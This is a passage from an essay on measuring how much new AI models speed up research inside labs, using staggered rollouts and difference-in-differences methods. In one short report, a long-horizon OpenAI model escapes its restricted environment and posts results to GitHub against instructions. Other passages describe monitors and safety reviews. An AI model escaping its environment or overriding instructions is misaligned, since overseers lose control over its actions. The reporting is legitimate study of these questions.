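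The direction of the bias is harder to predict for teams close to the model's builders. They often use unfinished versions before the official start, which raises their baseline and makes the gain look too small. But they also know the model's weaknesses and can ask for fixes, and the builders may have tuned it on tasks like theirs, which would make it more useful to them than to other teams. If these teams worked unusually hard in the month before the model was ready, their output may fall back afterwards and cancel part of the gain.

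When inference capacity (the computing power needed to run a model) is scarce, a company is likely to give it to its most important projects. Those projects often get more staff and more computing power for experiments at the same time. The model's measured effect on research speed can be much too high, because it includes the effects of everything else the company did to speed up the project. A weekly record of each team's staff and computing budget would reveal most of this bias.

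Including safety testers usually biases the estimated speedup downward, because they spend their early access examining the model instead of doing their normal work, so their own research seems to slow down. But if the outcome is the number of experiments they run, the model will seem to have sped them up, since every test of it counts as an experiment. It is best to leave them out of the comparison until they finish testing.

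Security approval probably has a smaller effect. Teams with approval to handle sensitive systems may be more senior, but difference-in-differences removes a fixed advantage like this. These teams may also have to work in more restricted environments, where a model can't use all its tools. That would make the estimate too low for teams that could use the model freely.

### What companies have published

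Anthropic has described in unusual detail how it staged internal access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had previously let staff use a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review during which only a small testing group could use the model, and kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen sets of tests, including a replay of a week of real requests from the company's coding agents. Anthropic then opened the model to wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

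This gap is close to useless for measuring uplift, because one day is too short for a difference in research output to appear and the early users were there to test the model. Anthropic plans to repeat the review with future models, but a lab that wanted to measure research speed would have to make other teams wait for weeks. Anthropic also found that a small group of users doesn't match the variety of settings in internal use, and it discovered the model's most worrying behaviour only later. A small early group would also limit a study of uplift, because it covers little of a lab's work.

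The length of time a company uses a model before release shows the gap between the company and the public, not the gap between teams inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives about six months for GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. For GPT-5 it cites three weeks of testing by outsiders, and the internal period may have been longer. Even with a long internal period, there would be no late teams to compare if every team got the model on the first day.

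Some models may never reach most teams. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Model 1, an internal model from Anthropic's August 2026 report that is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic does not expect to deploy it widely, even internally. A permanently restricted model would give an analyst far more than a day of data. But a company that permanently restricts a model probably has a special purpose for it, so the few teams that use it may be unlike any others in the lab.

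OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more detail on the long-running model that the company withdrew from its staff and later restored in limited form. The same model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one incident before the pause, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI published the account in July, several weeks after restoring limited access.

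OpenAI did not say which teams had the model or how it chose them. If it picked people with long, open-ended problems, the model probably helped them more than it would have helped a typical researcher. Only OpenAI has the facts needed to determine the direction of any other bias.

### When a company takes a model back

A withdrawal is the same design run backwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the teams that lost a model fell from 24 experiments a month to 18, while teams that had used the older model throughout fell from 16 to 15. Difference-in-differences gives

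(18 − 24) − (15 − 16) = −5

The affected teams completed 18 experiments without the model. They would have completed 23 if they had kept it, so the model had been multiplying their output by 23/18, or about 1.28.

This is correct only if the company changed nothing else for those teams, and after a safety incident it usually has good reason to change a lot. If the affected teams also spent 10% of their time that month on security repairs, they would have completed only 20.7 experiments even with the model. The true uplift is then 20.7/18, or 1.15, and ignoring the repairs makes the gain look nearly twice as large.

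Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how far one company's priorities moved. In early April, Anthropic began a security effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers out of model training, and stopped work on most new product features. The effort began months before the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July. The company had decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its defences had not kept up with its own use of agents.

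So the release of a new model can itself change what staff work on. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview in late February, so a study comparing research output before and after would have had only about five or six weeks until the security effort began. Teams returned to their normal work once they met strict criteria, and most had returned by early summer. These criteria were also an assignment rule, since they determined which teams resumed normal work first. A team that finished quickly may have had simpler systems or stronger engineers, and either could affect its later output.

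For about a month from April, Anthropic also froze changes to its production environments for reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks). It asked the environments' owners to test and repair them during the freeze, and it flagged more than 10% for problems. Output from this work would drop during such a freeze and might then rise above its old level because the environments were better. A study that spanned the freeze could mistake that rise for the effect of a new model.

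*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that, as part of the recovery from its restrictions after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads to its more secure environments first. Knowing this rule helps, but a fair comparison between teams is still difficult. Safety teams are likely to get more attention and computing power after an incident, so their output could rise faster than that of other teams even if the returning model added nothing.

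Security rules can also differ between models. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to work involving Astra, and from 7 August it required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covered. Suppose a new model makes a team 1.3 times as fast under ordinary rules, but stricter rules for that model cut output by 10%. The team's measured uplift would be 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17. That is the right figure for deciding whether to use the model under those rules, but it understates how much the model itself speeds up work.

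Restoring a model may not simply reverse the effect of removing it, either. Before OpenAI restored its long-horizon model, it trained the model to remember instructions better and added a monitor that could pause a session until the user had checked it. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Comparing output before and after the return would therefore measure the effect of a revised model with a cautious monitor, while the same comparison for the removal would measure the effect of the original model.

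People can also distort both comparisons by waiting. If researchers expect a model back within a month, they may put off the tasks it does best. Their output then falls by more than the model had added and jumps when they clear the backlog, so both estimates of uplift are too high. A longer window that includes the pause and the catch-up would help, as would a record of when people created each task.

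The suspension of Fable 5 avoids some of these problems because a government directive set its timing, regardless of what the affected developers had done. But those developers had chosen Fable 5, so they were not a random group even if the date of the withdrawal was close to random.

### Accidents that come close to chance

Sometimes a company decides which teams get a model first for reasons that have little to do with the teams. An analyst who finds such a case may be able to get a credible estimate from the rollout, even if the company chose the rest of the order deliberately.

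A capacity cap is the simplest example. Suppose a lab can run a new model for only 40 people, and 60 ask for access in a single morning. The lab serves them in order of request. The first person to ask may be much keener than the last, but number 40 and number 41 might have sent their messages seconds apart. The analyst can therefore compare only people 31 to 40, who got the model, with people 41 to 50, who did not.

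This works only if the lab fixed the cap before seeing the names. If a manager raises it from 40 to 43 to include three favourite engineers, chance no longer determines who falls on each side. The analyst should compare the order of requests with the order of access to see whether anyone got access out of turn. The two groups should also have had similar output, growth and use of the old model beforehand. With ten people on each side, though, finding no difference is only weak evidence that the groups were similar, because the analyst could detect only a very large one.

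People left out by the cap often go on a waiting list. Everyone on the list wanted the model, so comparing people who have received access with people still waiting removes the difference between those who ask and those who don't. The comparison is better if the lab admits people in batches whenever new hardware arrives, because a delivery date is unlikely to depend on how anyone's research is going. The analyst should group people by their original place on the list, even if they later swapped places or dropped out. Those who drop out may be the ones who found they could manage without the model, and excluding them would make the remaining group less comparable. As with a withdrawal, people who know their turn is coming may save up suitable tasks.

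An analyst can estimate a new model's effect without random assignment if the lab uses an eligibility cut-off. Suppose a lab gives the model first to teams whose members spent an average of at least $500 a day on the old one in January. A team at $510 is much like a team at $490, even though teams far above the cut-off differ from teams far below it. The standard method, called regression discontinuity, fits one line relating output to spending for teams above the cut-off and another for teams below it, then compares the two lines at $500. If the first line gives 24 experiments a month at that point and the second gives 21, the new model multiplied output at the cut-off by 24/21, or about 1.14.

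The same calculation with output from before the rollout should show no jump. If the lines already stood at 22 and 21 then, the teams just above the cut-off were already ahead, and the gain was closer to 24/22, or 1.09. The analyst should also count the teams on each side. An unusual cluster just above $500 would suggest that managers learned of the rule and raised their spending to qualify. Finally, the cut-off must not determine access to anything else that could affect output. If teams above $500 also get a dedicated support engineer, the jump measures the combined effect of the engineer and the model.

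Cut-offs leave few teams to compare. A lab with 60 teams might have only eight close enough to the line to be comparable, and the result would apply only to teams like those. A rule that applies to individuals instead of teams gives the analyst more cases to compare. A company with more applicants than places could also draw lots, which would deliberately create the comparable groups that the analyst otherwise has to look for.

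### Being offered a model and using it

All of these methods compare people who were offered the new model with people who were not. Some of the first group will ignore it, and some of the second will find a way to use it. The effect of the offer is therefore usually smaller than the effect of using the model.

It is tempting to fix this by comparing people who used the model with people who didn't, but that would undo the benefit of a good assignment rule. People choose when to start using a tool. One might wait until a deadline has passed, when their output would have changed anyway, while another might start because a project has just reached a stage that suits the model. The safer approach keeps everyone in the group that the rule put them in and then adjusts for the difference in use:

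effect of use = effect of offer ÷ (share of the offered group using the model − share of the other group using it)

If the offer raises output by 14%, and 80% of the early group and 10% of the late group use the model, the effect of using it is 14% ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%. An analyst who missed the late group's hidden use would divide by 0.80 and get 17.5%.

The division is valid only if the assignment was close to random and the offer affected output only by getting people to use the model. If early access came with training sessions or extra computing power, those could raise output even among people who didn't use the model, and the whole gain would be wrongly attributed to the model. The division also assumes that the offer didn't put anyone off using the model. Under these assumptions, the 20% applies to people who used the model because of the offer. It may not hold for enthusiasts who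 got hold of the model anyway or for people who ignored it.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as use. Daily spending at OpenAI differs more than tenfold between typical and heavy users, so a yes-or-no measure would group very different people together. If using the model once counts, nearly everyone offered it will qualify, and the adjustment will barely change the estimate. If the threshold is an hour a day, people who gain from lighter use will count as non-users, and the formula will exaggerate the effect on those counted as users. The lab should set the definition before looking at the results and show how much the estimate changes under other definitions.

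For a company deciding whether to give its late teams a model, the effect of the offer is usually the more relevant number, since the company can grant access but can't make people benefit from it. But the effect measured in the early teams may not apply to the late ones. If only 40% of people in the late teams would use the model, and each gained the same 20%, the offer would raise those teams' output by 8%, a little over half the early teams' increase.

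## Estimating the effect from a staggered schedule

To estimate incremental uplift from an access table, an analyst groups the teams by access date, chooses the teams to compare them with, estimates the effect for each group in each week, and averages the results. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) sets out this procedure for any treatment that reaches groups at different times and then stays in place.

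### From access dates to an average

The analyst groups teams by the week the company gave them access, not the week they began using the model. In the six-team access table, chip software and data cleaning therefore form one group, although data cleaning started three weeks late. The model training team had unfinished versions early, so the analyst should either take its baseline from before 10 February or leave the team out.

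In any given week, the comparison group is the teams that have not yet received the new model, called the not-yet-treated teams. A team leaves this group permanently when it gets access. Callaway and Sant'Anna also allow a comparison with units that never get the treatment, but a lab rarely has a suitable group, because teams that never receive a general-purpose model probably do very different work from those that do.

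The effect for the group that got access in week g, measured in week t, is

ATT(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | G = g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | Dₜ = 0]

ATT is the average treatment effect on the treated. Y is a team's output, and E means an average over teams. G = g selects the teams that got access in week g, and Dₜ = 0 selects those still without access in week t. This is ordinary difference-in-differences, done once for every group and week, with the group's last week without the model as the baseline.

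In the invented example below, a lab with 20 teams rolls out a model in three waves. The figures are experiments per team per week.

| Group | Teams | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Access in week 3 | 4 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| Access in week 5 | 6 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Access in week 7 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 16 |

By week 4, the first group had gained 6 experiments since week 2, while the 16 waiting teams had gained 2, so the effect is 4. By week 6, only the last ten teams were still waiting. They had gained 4 since week 2 and the first group had gained 9, so the effect is 5. For the second group, the baseline is week 4. It had gained 5 by week 6 while the waiting teams gained 2, so the effect is 3. The full set of estimates is:

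| Group | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Access in week 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access in week 5 | | | 1 | 3 |

The first group's average effect is 4 and the second group's is 2. Weighting them by their numbers of teams gives

(4 × 4 + 6 × 2) ÷ 10 = 2.8

Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest this as a general-purpose summary. A plain average over all 28 team-weeks with access would give 3.1, because it puts more weight on groups that have had the model for longer. Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things, so researchers have to state which one they are reporting.

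Each team in the first group completed 105 experiments in weeks 3 to 6 and would have completed 89 without the new model, an uplift of 1.18. For the second group the figures are 42 and 38, an uplift of 1.11. There is no estimate for the last group, which makes up half the lab.

The waiting teams may also do a different mix of work from the early teams. Suppose that 75% of the early teams mostly write code, but 25% of the waiting teams do. Over the period, the waiting coding teams gain 4 experiments and the other waiting teams gain none, so the waiting teams gain 1 on average. If the early teams gain 5, the estimated effect is 4. But a waiting group with the early teams' mix of work would have gained 3, which reduces the estimated effect to 2.

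Callaway and Sant'Anna describe two ways to make this correction. An analyst can predict each team's change in output from its characteristics, or weight the waiting teams to resemble the early ones. They prefer a method that combines the two and is valid if either the prediction or the weighting is modeled correctly. The characteristics must date from before the rollout. Adjusting for the hours a team now spends with coding agents could remove part of the effect, since the new AI model may have changed those hours. The correction also requires some waiting teams of each kind, so a lab with 20 teams can probably adjust for only one or two characteristics.

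### Why the usual regression can return zero

Many analysts would skip these steps and run a two-way fixed effects regression:

output = team effect + period effect + β × access

Access is 1 when a team has the new model and 0 otherwise. The team effect absorbs fixed differences between teams, and the period effect absorbs changes that all teams share. With one early group, one late group and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences estimate. With three periods it can be badly wrong, as this invented example shows:

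| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early team (access from month 2) | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Late team (access from month 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Suppose both teams' output would have stayed at 100 without the new model. In that case, the model raised the early team's output by 10 in month 2 and 30 in month 3, and the late team's by 10 in month 3. The regression's estimate of β is exactly zero.

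Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, explains why. He proves that β is a weighted average of every two-group, before-and-after comparison that the data contain. This example contains two, with equal weights:

early team gains access: (110 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 10

late team gains access: (110 − 100) − (130 − 110) = −10

β = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

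The second calculation uses the early team as a control, although that team already has the model. Its output rose by 20 in month 3 because it was getting more out of the model. Subtracting this rise assumes that the late team's output would have grown by the same amount without the model, so the late team appears to have lost 10.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, reach the same result by working out the weight that the regression puts on each true effect. For a schedule like this one, the weights are 1 on the early team's first month with the model, −½ on its second, and ½ on the late team's first:

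1 × 10 − ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 0

The negative weight means that the more the early team improves in month 3, the worse the model looks. If the early team had gained 50 instead of 30, β would have been −10. The weight is negative because the regression, in effect, predicts each team's access from averages. The early team had access in two-thirds of the months, both teams had it in month 3, and access was 50% overall, so the prediction for the early team in month 3 is ⅔ + 1 − ½, or 117%. Its actual access was only 100%, so the regression treats that month as if the team had less access than usual.

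If the effect had been 10 in all three cases, β would have been 10. The regression fails when the effect changes over time, and the effect of a new model on research very likely does, since people need time to learn what it can do.

*Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2018) shows that giving each month since access its own coefficient isn't enough to fix the estimate when groups respond differently, because each coefficient can include effects from other months. The coefficient for the first month with the model might then partly reflect what happened in the third.

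Goodman-Bacon found a real case of the problem in a study of US divorce law. The regression implied that allowing one spouse to divorce without the other's consent led to about 3 fewer suicides per million women. But the effect grew over time, and he puts the average reduction closer to 5.

Jakiela's *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) gives a quick check for negative weights, and found them on about 26% of the treated observations in a study of countries that abolished primary school fees. Dropping the last periods, or keeping only a fixed number of periods after treatment, can remove the negative weights. In the three-month example, dropping month 3 leaves only the comparison between the early team and a late team that doesn't yet have the model, and the regression correctly returns 10.

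### How often the choice of method matters

In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers, comparing the regression with two newer methods. One averages clean comparisons, as Callaway and Sant'Anna do. The other, imputation, fits team and period effects using only untreated observations, then predicts what treated teams would have produced without the treatment. The estimate changed sign in 14.9% of comparisons with the averaging method and 12.0% with imputation. In most of those cases, the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, and Hull concludes that negative weights may be a less serious problem in practice than in theory.

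The disagreement is larger in business research. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied Hull's protocol to 355 results from 40 papers and found sign changes in 25.1% of comparisons with the averaging method and 18.0% with imputation. He notes that these studies often cover a single firm's or platform's decisions, with few adoption dates and short records, and that early adopters may respond differently from late ones. A lab rollout has all of these features. It usually also lacks a never-treated group, and the absence of one was the clearest predictor of sign changes with imputation. But the comparisons come from only about 30 papers, so a single paper can shift the figures considerably.

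The newer methods are less precise because they discard the bad comparisons. Their standard errors were 9% to 40% larger than the regression's on average in Hull's sample, and 30% to 61% larger in Proserpio's. This loss of precision matters for a lab with few teams, but the newer methods are still the better choice. The regression gets some of its precision from control teams that already have the model, which can pull the estimate towards zero or make it negative.

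### What earlier months can show about parallel trends

Clean comparisons still assume parallel trends between each group and the teams still waiting. In the first version of their paper, Callaway and Sant'Anna call this assumption "fundamentally untestable".

A pre-trend test checks whether the groups followed parallel trends before any of them had the new model. The analyst applies the same subtraction to pairs of earlier months, when the true effect should be zero. A result clearly different from zero suggests that the trends were not parallel. When Callaway and Sant'Anna studied how minimum wages affect teenage employment, the test rejected parallel trends between states that raised their minimum wage and states that did not. They still found evidence against parallel trends after adjusting for the states' characteristics, so they advised readers to treat the estimates with care.

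Passing the test is weaker evidence, because trends that were parallel before access might have diverged afterwards even without the model. The test may also miss a large difference. Suppose that early teams' output grows 3 percentage points a month faster than late teams', as in the earlier example of a false gain, and that the test measures this difference with a standard error of 2 points. The test would miss the difference about two-thirds of the time, even though the difference would create a false gain of 6% within two months. Some rollouts don't allow a test at all. In the three-month example, the early team has only one month without the model, so it has no earlier trend to check.

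It's also unwise to try several comparison groups and keep the one that passes. Callaway and Sant'Anna warn that choosing between versions of the assumption this way can seriously distort the final inference. They recommend basing the choice of comparison group on knowledge of the setting, which here means the assignment rule.

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a range. The analyst assumes that the difference in trends after access is at most M times the largest difference between consecutive periods before it. Suppose the estimated effect is 10 experiments in the first month after access, and before access the two groups' monthly changes never differed by more than 3. Ignoring sampling error:

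M = 1: effect between 10 − 3 and 10 + 3, or 7 to 13

M = 2: effect between 10 − 6 and 10 + 6, or 4 to 16

The range first includes zero at M = 10/3, the breakdown value. The conclusion that the model helped therefore holds unless the trends diverged more than about 3.3 times as much after access as they ever did before.

Estimates for later months are less certain because differences in trend accumulate. If the estimate is also 10 in the second month, then with M = 1 the trends could have diverged by 3 in each month, or 6 in total, so the range is 4 to 16. The breakdown value falls to about 1.7.

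Another restriction limits how much the difference in trends can change from month to month. Suppose the early teams had been gaining 3 experiments a month on the late teams. If that gain would have continued unchanged without the new model, the true effect in the first month is 10 − 3, or 7. If the gain could have changed by up to 1, the effect is between 6 and 8. Notes on a talk by Roth, *Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends Might Be Violated* (2023), recommend choosing a restriction based on the kind of violation that seems most concerning. The multiple M suits sudden shocks that affect the groups differently, such as a conference deadline for some teams, while a limit on changes in the trend suits gradual changes, such as steady hiring.

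Both methods need enough data from before access to show how much the groups usually diverge. If that data covers only two unusually calm months, the range will be too narrow. A lab can avoid this by starting to record output well before the rollout.

### Logs or levels

Trends can be parallel in the number of experiments but not in percentages, or the other way round. Suppose early teams complete 20 experiments a month and late teams 10, and a faster computing cluster then raises everyone's output by 10%, to 22 and 11. If we compare raw counts, early teams gain one more experiment a month than late teams, and we would wrongly attribute that difference to the new model even if it had no effect. The difference disappears if we compare logarithms, because both groups' output grew by the same percentage.

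If the lab instead gives each team enough computing power for two more experiments, output rises to 22 for the early teams and 12 for the late teams. Comparing the changes in levels correctly gives no effect. Comparing them in logs makes the new model appear to reduce output by about 8%, because the early teams' output grew by 10% and the late teams' by 20%.

Uplift is a ratio, so logs give it directly. If the estimate in logs is b, the uplift is eᵇ. For the first invented table, where early teams went from 20 to 26 experiments and late teams from 16 to 18, the calculation is

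(26 ÷ 20) ÷ (18 ÷ 16) ≈ 1.16

The estimate in levels was 1.18. The gap is small because the groups began at similar levels, and it would have been zero if they had begun at the same level.

The choice between logs and levels should depend on what makes output grow when no new model arrives and on which measure kept the groups more nearly parallel before the rollout, not just on the convenience of reading off a ratio. Averaging logs gives every team equal weight, so doubling a two-person team's output counts as much as doubling a 40-person team's. Zero output has no logarithm, so weeks in which a team finishes nothing are a good reason to use longer periods or compare group totals. If logs and levels give very different answers, the result depends on an assumption about growth that the lab needs to defend.

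### Work postponed until the model arrives

Researchers may save up work for a new model, just as they may for the return of a withdrawn one. Suppose a team normally completes 100 experiments a month. In the month before it gets access, it postpones 10 and completes 90. The next month, it completes 115 with the new model and works overtime to finish the 10 it postponed, for a total of 125. The output of the teams still waiting for access does not change.

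difference-in-differences: 125 − 90 = 35

Over the two months, the team completed 215 experiments instead of 200, so the model added 15. The estimate is more than twice that because the 10 postponed experiments affect it twice, by lowering the baseline and by raising later output.

Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can allow for anticipation if the analyst knows how far ahead it starts. If teams change their behaviour up to one month before access, the baseline must come from the month before that. The estimated effect here is then 125 − 100 = 25, which still includes the backlog of postponed work. Including the month of postponement, when output was 10 below normal, reduces the total effect to 25 − 10 = 15.

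Comparison teams may also postpone work while they wait for access. If they put off 5 experiments each, the early teams' estimated gain will be 5 experiments per team too high. The analyst therefore has to exclude teams that are about to get access from the comparison group. In the 20-team example, allowing for one week of anticipation would rule out the second group as a comparison in week 4. It would also remove every estimate for week 6, because the last group is then one week from access. Callaway and Sant'Anna point out that allowing for anticipation also requires parallel trends to hold for longer.

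If the start of anticipation is unknown, it is hard to tell postponement apart from a difference in trends. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, writes the effect in the first period after access as

effect = difference-in-differences estimate + anticipation effect − difference in trends

Suppose the early teams' output falls by 10 relative to the late teams' just before access. The estimate is too high by 10 if the early teams were postponing work, and too low by 10 if they were on a slower trend that would have continued. The output figures before access look the same in both cases.

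Fenaroli sets limits on both problems at once and finds the combinations that would overturn the result. She applies this method to Medicare Part D, the US programme that extended prescription drug coverage to older people, who had reason to delay purchases until it began. Allowing for such delays made the estimated rise in drug spending less robust, but it still held if the trends diverged no more after the programme began than they had before. Her main analysis assumes that the comparison group does not anticipate treatment, whereas late teams in a lab usually know that they will get the model later.

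A lab can reduce the problem by giving teams little notice of their access dates and recording which tasks they put on hold.

### Learning after the model arrives

To see how the effect changes as people learn, the analyst can average the estimates by time since access instead of by calendar week. In the 20-team example, this gives 1.4 in the first week with the model, 3.4 in the second, and 5 in both the third and fourth.

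The rise from 3.4 to 5 overstates the learning. The estimates for the first two weeks include both groups, but the later ones include only the first group, which has had the model longer and gained more from the start. The effect for that group rose only from 4 to 5. Callaway and Sant'Anna address this by following the same groups throughout. An analyst could report the first two weeks for both groups, then the longer series for the first group alone.

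A short gap can also lead to an underestimate of the long-run effect, because people take time to learn to use a new model. If they need three months to change how they work but the late teams wait only one, the estimate covers only the early teams' first month, when they are least productive with the model. Output may even fall at first while researchers rewrite their tools. If the estimated effect is still rising in the last week of the gap, it understates the long-run effect, but the data can't show by how much.

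A postponed backlog has the opposite pattern, with output high at first and then falling. When the two happen together, the curve can look flat, as though the model had a steady effect from the first day, so a flat curve doesn't rule out either.

### When the last team gets access

The comparison ends when the last team receives the new model, because no team is left without it to compare against. In the three-month example, this happens in month 3, so the analyst can estimate only the early team's effect of 10 in month 2. The three true effects average nearly 17, but the month 3 effects, 30 for the early team and 10 for the late team, can't be estimated from the output figures without a further assumption, such as that both teams would have stayed at 100 without the new model.

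Imputation also cannot estimate a period effect for a month in which every unit has the treatment, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. The usual regression still returns a coefficient when the data include such months, so the problem is easy to overlook. An analyst should check whether any team was still waiting for the new model in every week that contributes to the result.

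The comparison can become fragile long before it ends. If only one team is still waiting, a week of illness on that team will look like a gain from the new model on every other team. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) note that the usual standard errors rely on a large number of independent clusters (here, teams), so they will be unreliable once the comparison group is this small. Spillover between teams can bias the comparison even before the group shrinks that far.

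The best remedy is to decide before the rollout how long to allow for the effect to settle, and to keep a reasonably large group without the new model for that long. If the company can't delay access that long, the report should cover only the weeks when there was a comparison group.

### When the next model arrives first

A lab may also release a second new model before the late teams have received the first. Suppose every team uses model A in February and completes 100 experiments. The early teams get model B in March and model C in April, while the late teams keep using A and completing 100 experiments a month.

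| | February | March | April |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early teams' model | A | B | C |
| Early teams' output | 100 | 120 | 143 |
| Early teams' output if they had kept B | | 120 | 130 |
| Late teams' output with A | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The March comparison gives an incremental uplift of 1.20 for B. In April, the early teams produce 1.43 times as much as the late teams. B's uplift alone would have reached 1.30, and C added the rest. An analyst who recorded only that the early teams had "the new model" would wrongly conclude that B's effect had more than doubled as people learned to use it.

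Measuring C's uplift from the change since March is also wrong, because it gives 143/120, or 1.19, while C's true incremental uplift is 143/130, or 1.10. The late teams never had B, so they can't show how much the early teams would have improved with another month of it.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) stresses the need to compare groups that started with the same treatment. For C, that means taking the teams that were using B in March and comparing those that moved to C with those that kept B. A lab can create this comparison by leaving some of its early teams on B when C arrives. Those teams lose little, since B is still better than what the late teams have.

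Putting a separate variable for each model into the usual regression does not solve the problem. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that each coefficient mixes the effect of its own treatment with the effects of the others, so the coefficient for B could partly reflect the effect of C. Leaving C out also biases the estimate for B, though sometimes by less.

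If no team stayed on B, the lab can still measure the value of early access. It can define the treatment as having B or any later model, so that teams stay treated once they start, as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method requires. The April estimate of 1.43 then correctly measures the advantage of teams that receive each new model first over teams still using A. It shouldn't be used as the uplift of B or C, or included in a chain of estimates that also counts either model separately.

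### What to demand from a reported estimate

A reader should expect a report to give:

- every team's access date, how much each team used the model, and the reason for leaving any team out
- the number of teams still waiting in each week of the comparison
- the effect for each group and week, and the weights behind the average
- the differences between groups before access, with their uncertainty, and how large a difference in trends would overturn the result
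- the estimate in both logs and levels
- when teams learned their access dates, and any evidence that they postponed work
- the old and new model behind each estimate, including any other model that arrived during the study

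## Choosing outcomes and finding enough data

Most of the examples so far have counted experiments, because experiments are easy to count. The same model could have a very different measured effect on another outcome. Teams might double their use of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on the first day, run 50% more experiments within a month, and still contribute nothing extra to the lab's next model.

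The table below orders six outcomes by how soon a new model could change them. The times are rough and will differ between labs.

| Outcome | First responds after | Link to research progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Hours | Very weak | Measures what goes into research, not what comes out |
| Code merged | Days | Weak | Models can write wordy or unnecessary code |
| Experiments run | Days to weeks | Weak to moderate | Extra experiments may teach little |
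| Time to finish a defined task | Days to weeks | Moderate | Leaves out work that nobody can define in advance |
| Blind-rated results | One to three months | Strong | Few results, and raters disagree |
| Gains adopted in a training run | Several months | Very strong | Rare, and the date depends on the training schedule |

### From tokens to training runs

Token use can mislead in either direction. An agent that fails three times before it succeeds uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once, so a better model can lower the count. If a lab measures use in dollars, a more expensive model raises the figure even if usage stays the same. Token counts are still useful for showing who used the model and how heavily, which an analyst needs to know to adjust for people who had access but didn't use it.

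The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports a 124-fold rise since December in "output for the typical research employee". The quoted sentence is about agent usage, so "output" presumably means what the agents wrote, but such a figure is easy to mistake for research output.

Merged code is a slightly better measure, because somebody had to accept it. OpenAI's code per active contributor has risen several-fold since before 2025, but this average depends on who counts as active. If a new model lets people who never wrote code make one small change each, they lower the average even though they add to the lab's output. In a staged comparison, the analyst should set the list of people before the rollout and count everyone on it, including those who merged nothing.

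Experiments are closer to research, but the average experiment can become less valuable as a team runs more of them. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement. A new model lets it run 30, but the extra ten test ideas that the team used to think weren't worth trying, and only one in 50 of those leads to an improvement.

experiments: 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5

improvements: (1 + 0.2) ÷ 1 = 1.2

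Timing a defined task avoids this problem because both groups have to reach the same result. The lab writes the tasks and the test for completion before anyone has the new model, and includes the time people spend checking the model's work. Averaging the times for finished tasks alone can make the new model look less useful than it is. If teams with the old model finish only six of ten tasks before they get the new one, and teams with the new model finish nine in the same period, the average leaves out the four hardest tasks for the first group and only the hardest for the second. Comparing the share of tasks finished by a fixed date avoids this error.

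For blind-rated results, experienced researchers judge a team's findings without knowing which model the team had. The lab should draw the findings at random, because otherwise a team that produces three times as many can choose its best from a larger set. It should also have someone rewrite the summaries of the findings in a common style, since raters may recognise a model's prose. Two or three people should rate each finding so the analyst can see how much they disagree.

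Of the six outcomes, a gain adopted in a training run is the closest to what the lab wants. OpenAI says capabilities advance when researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build infrastructure to test it at scale, catch the bugs and integrate it into a core training run, and that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. An adopted gain has passed all of these steps.

Labs sometimes report who had the ideas behind a model, but this doesn't measure research speed. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's pre-training researchers attributed every central idea to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only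 after the agent suggested a change. Even if people had every idea, AI could have sped up the research a great deal by testing those ideas sooner.

### What fits inside the gap

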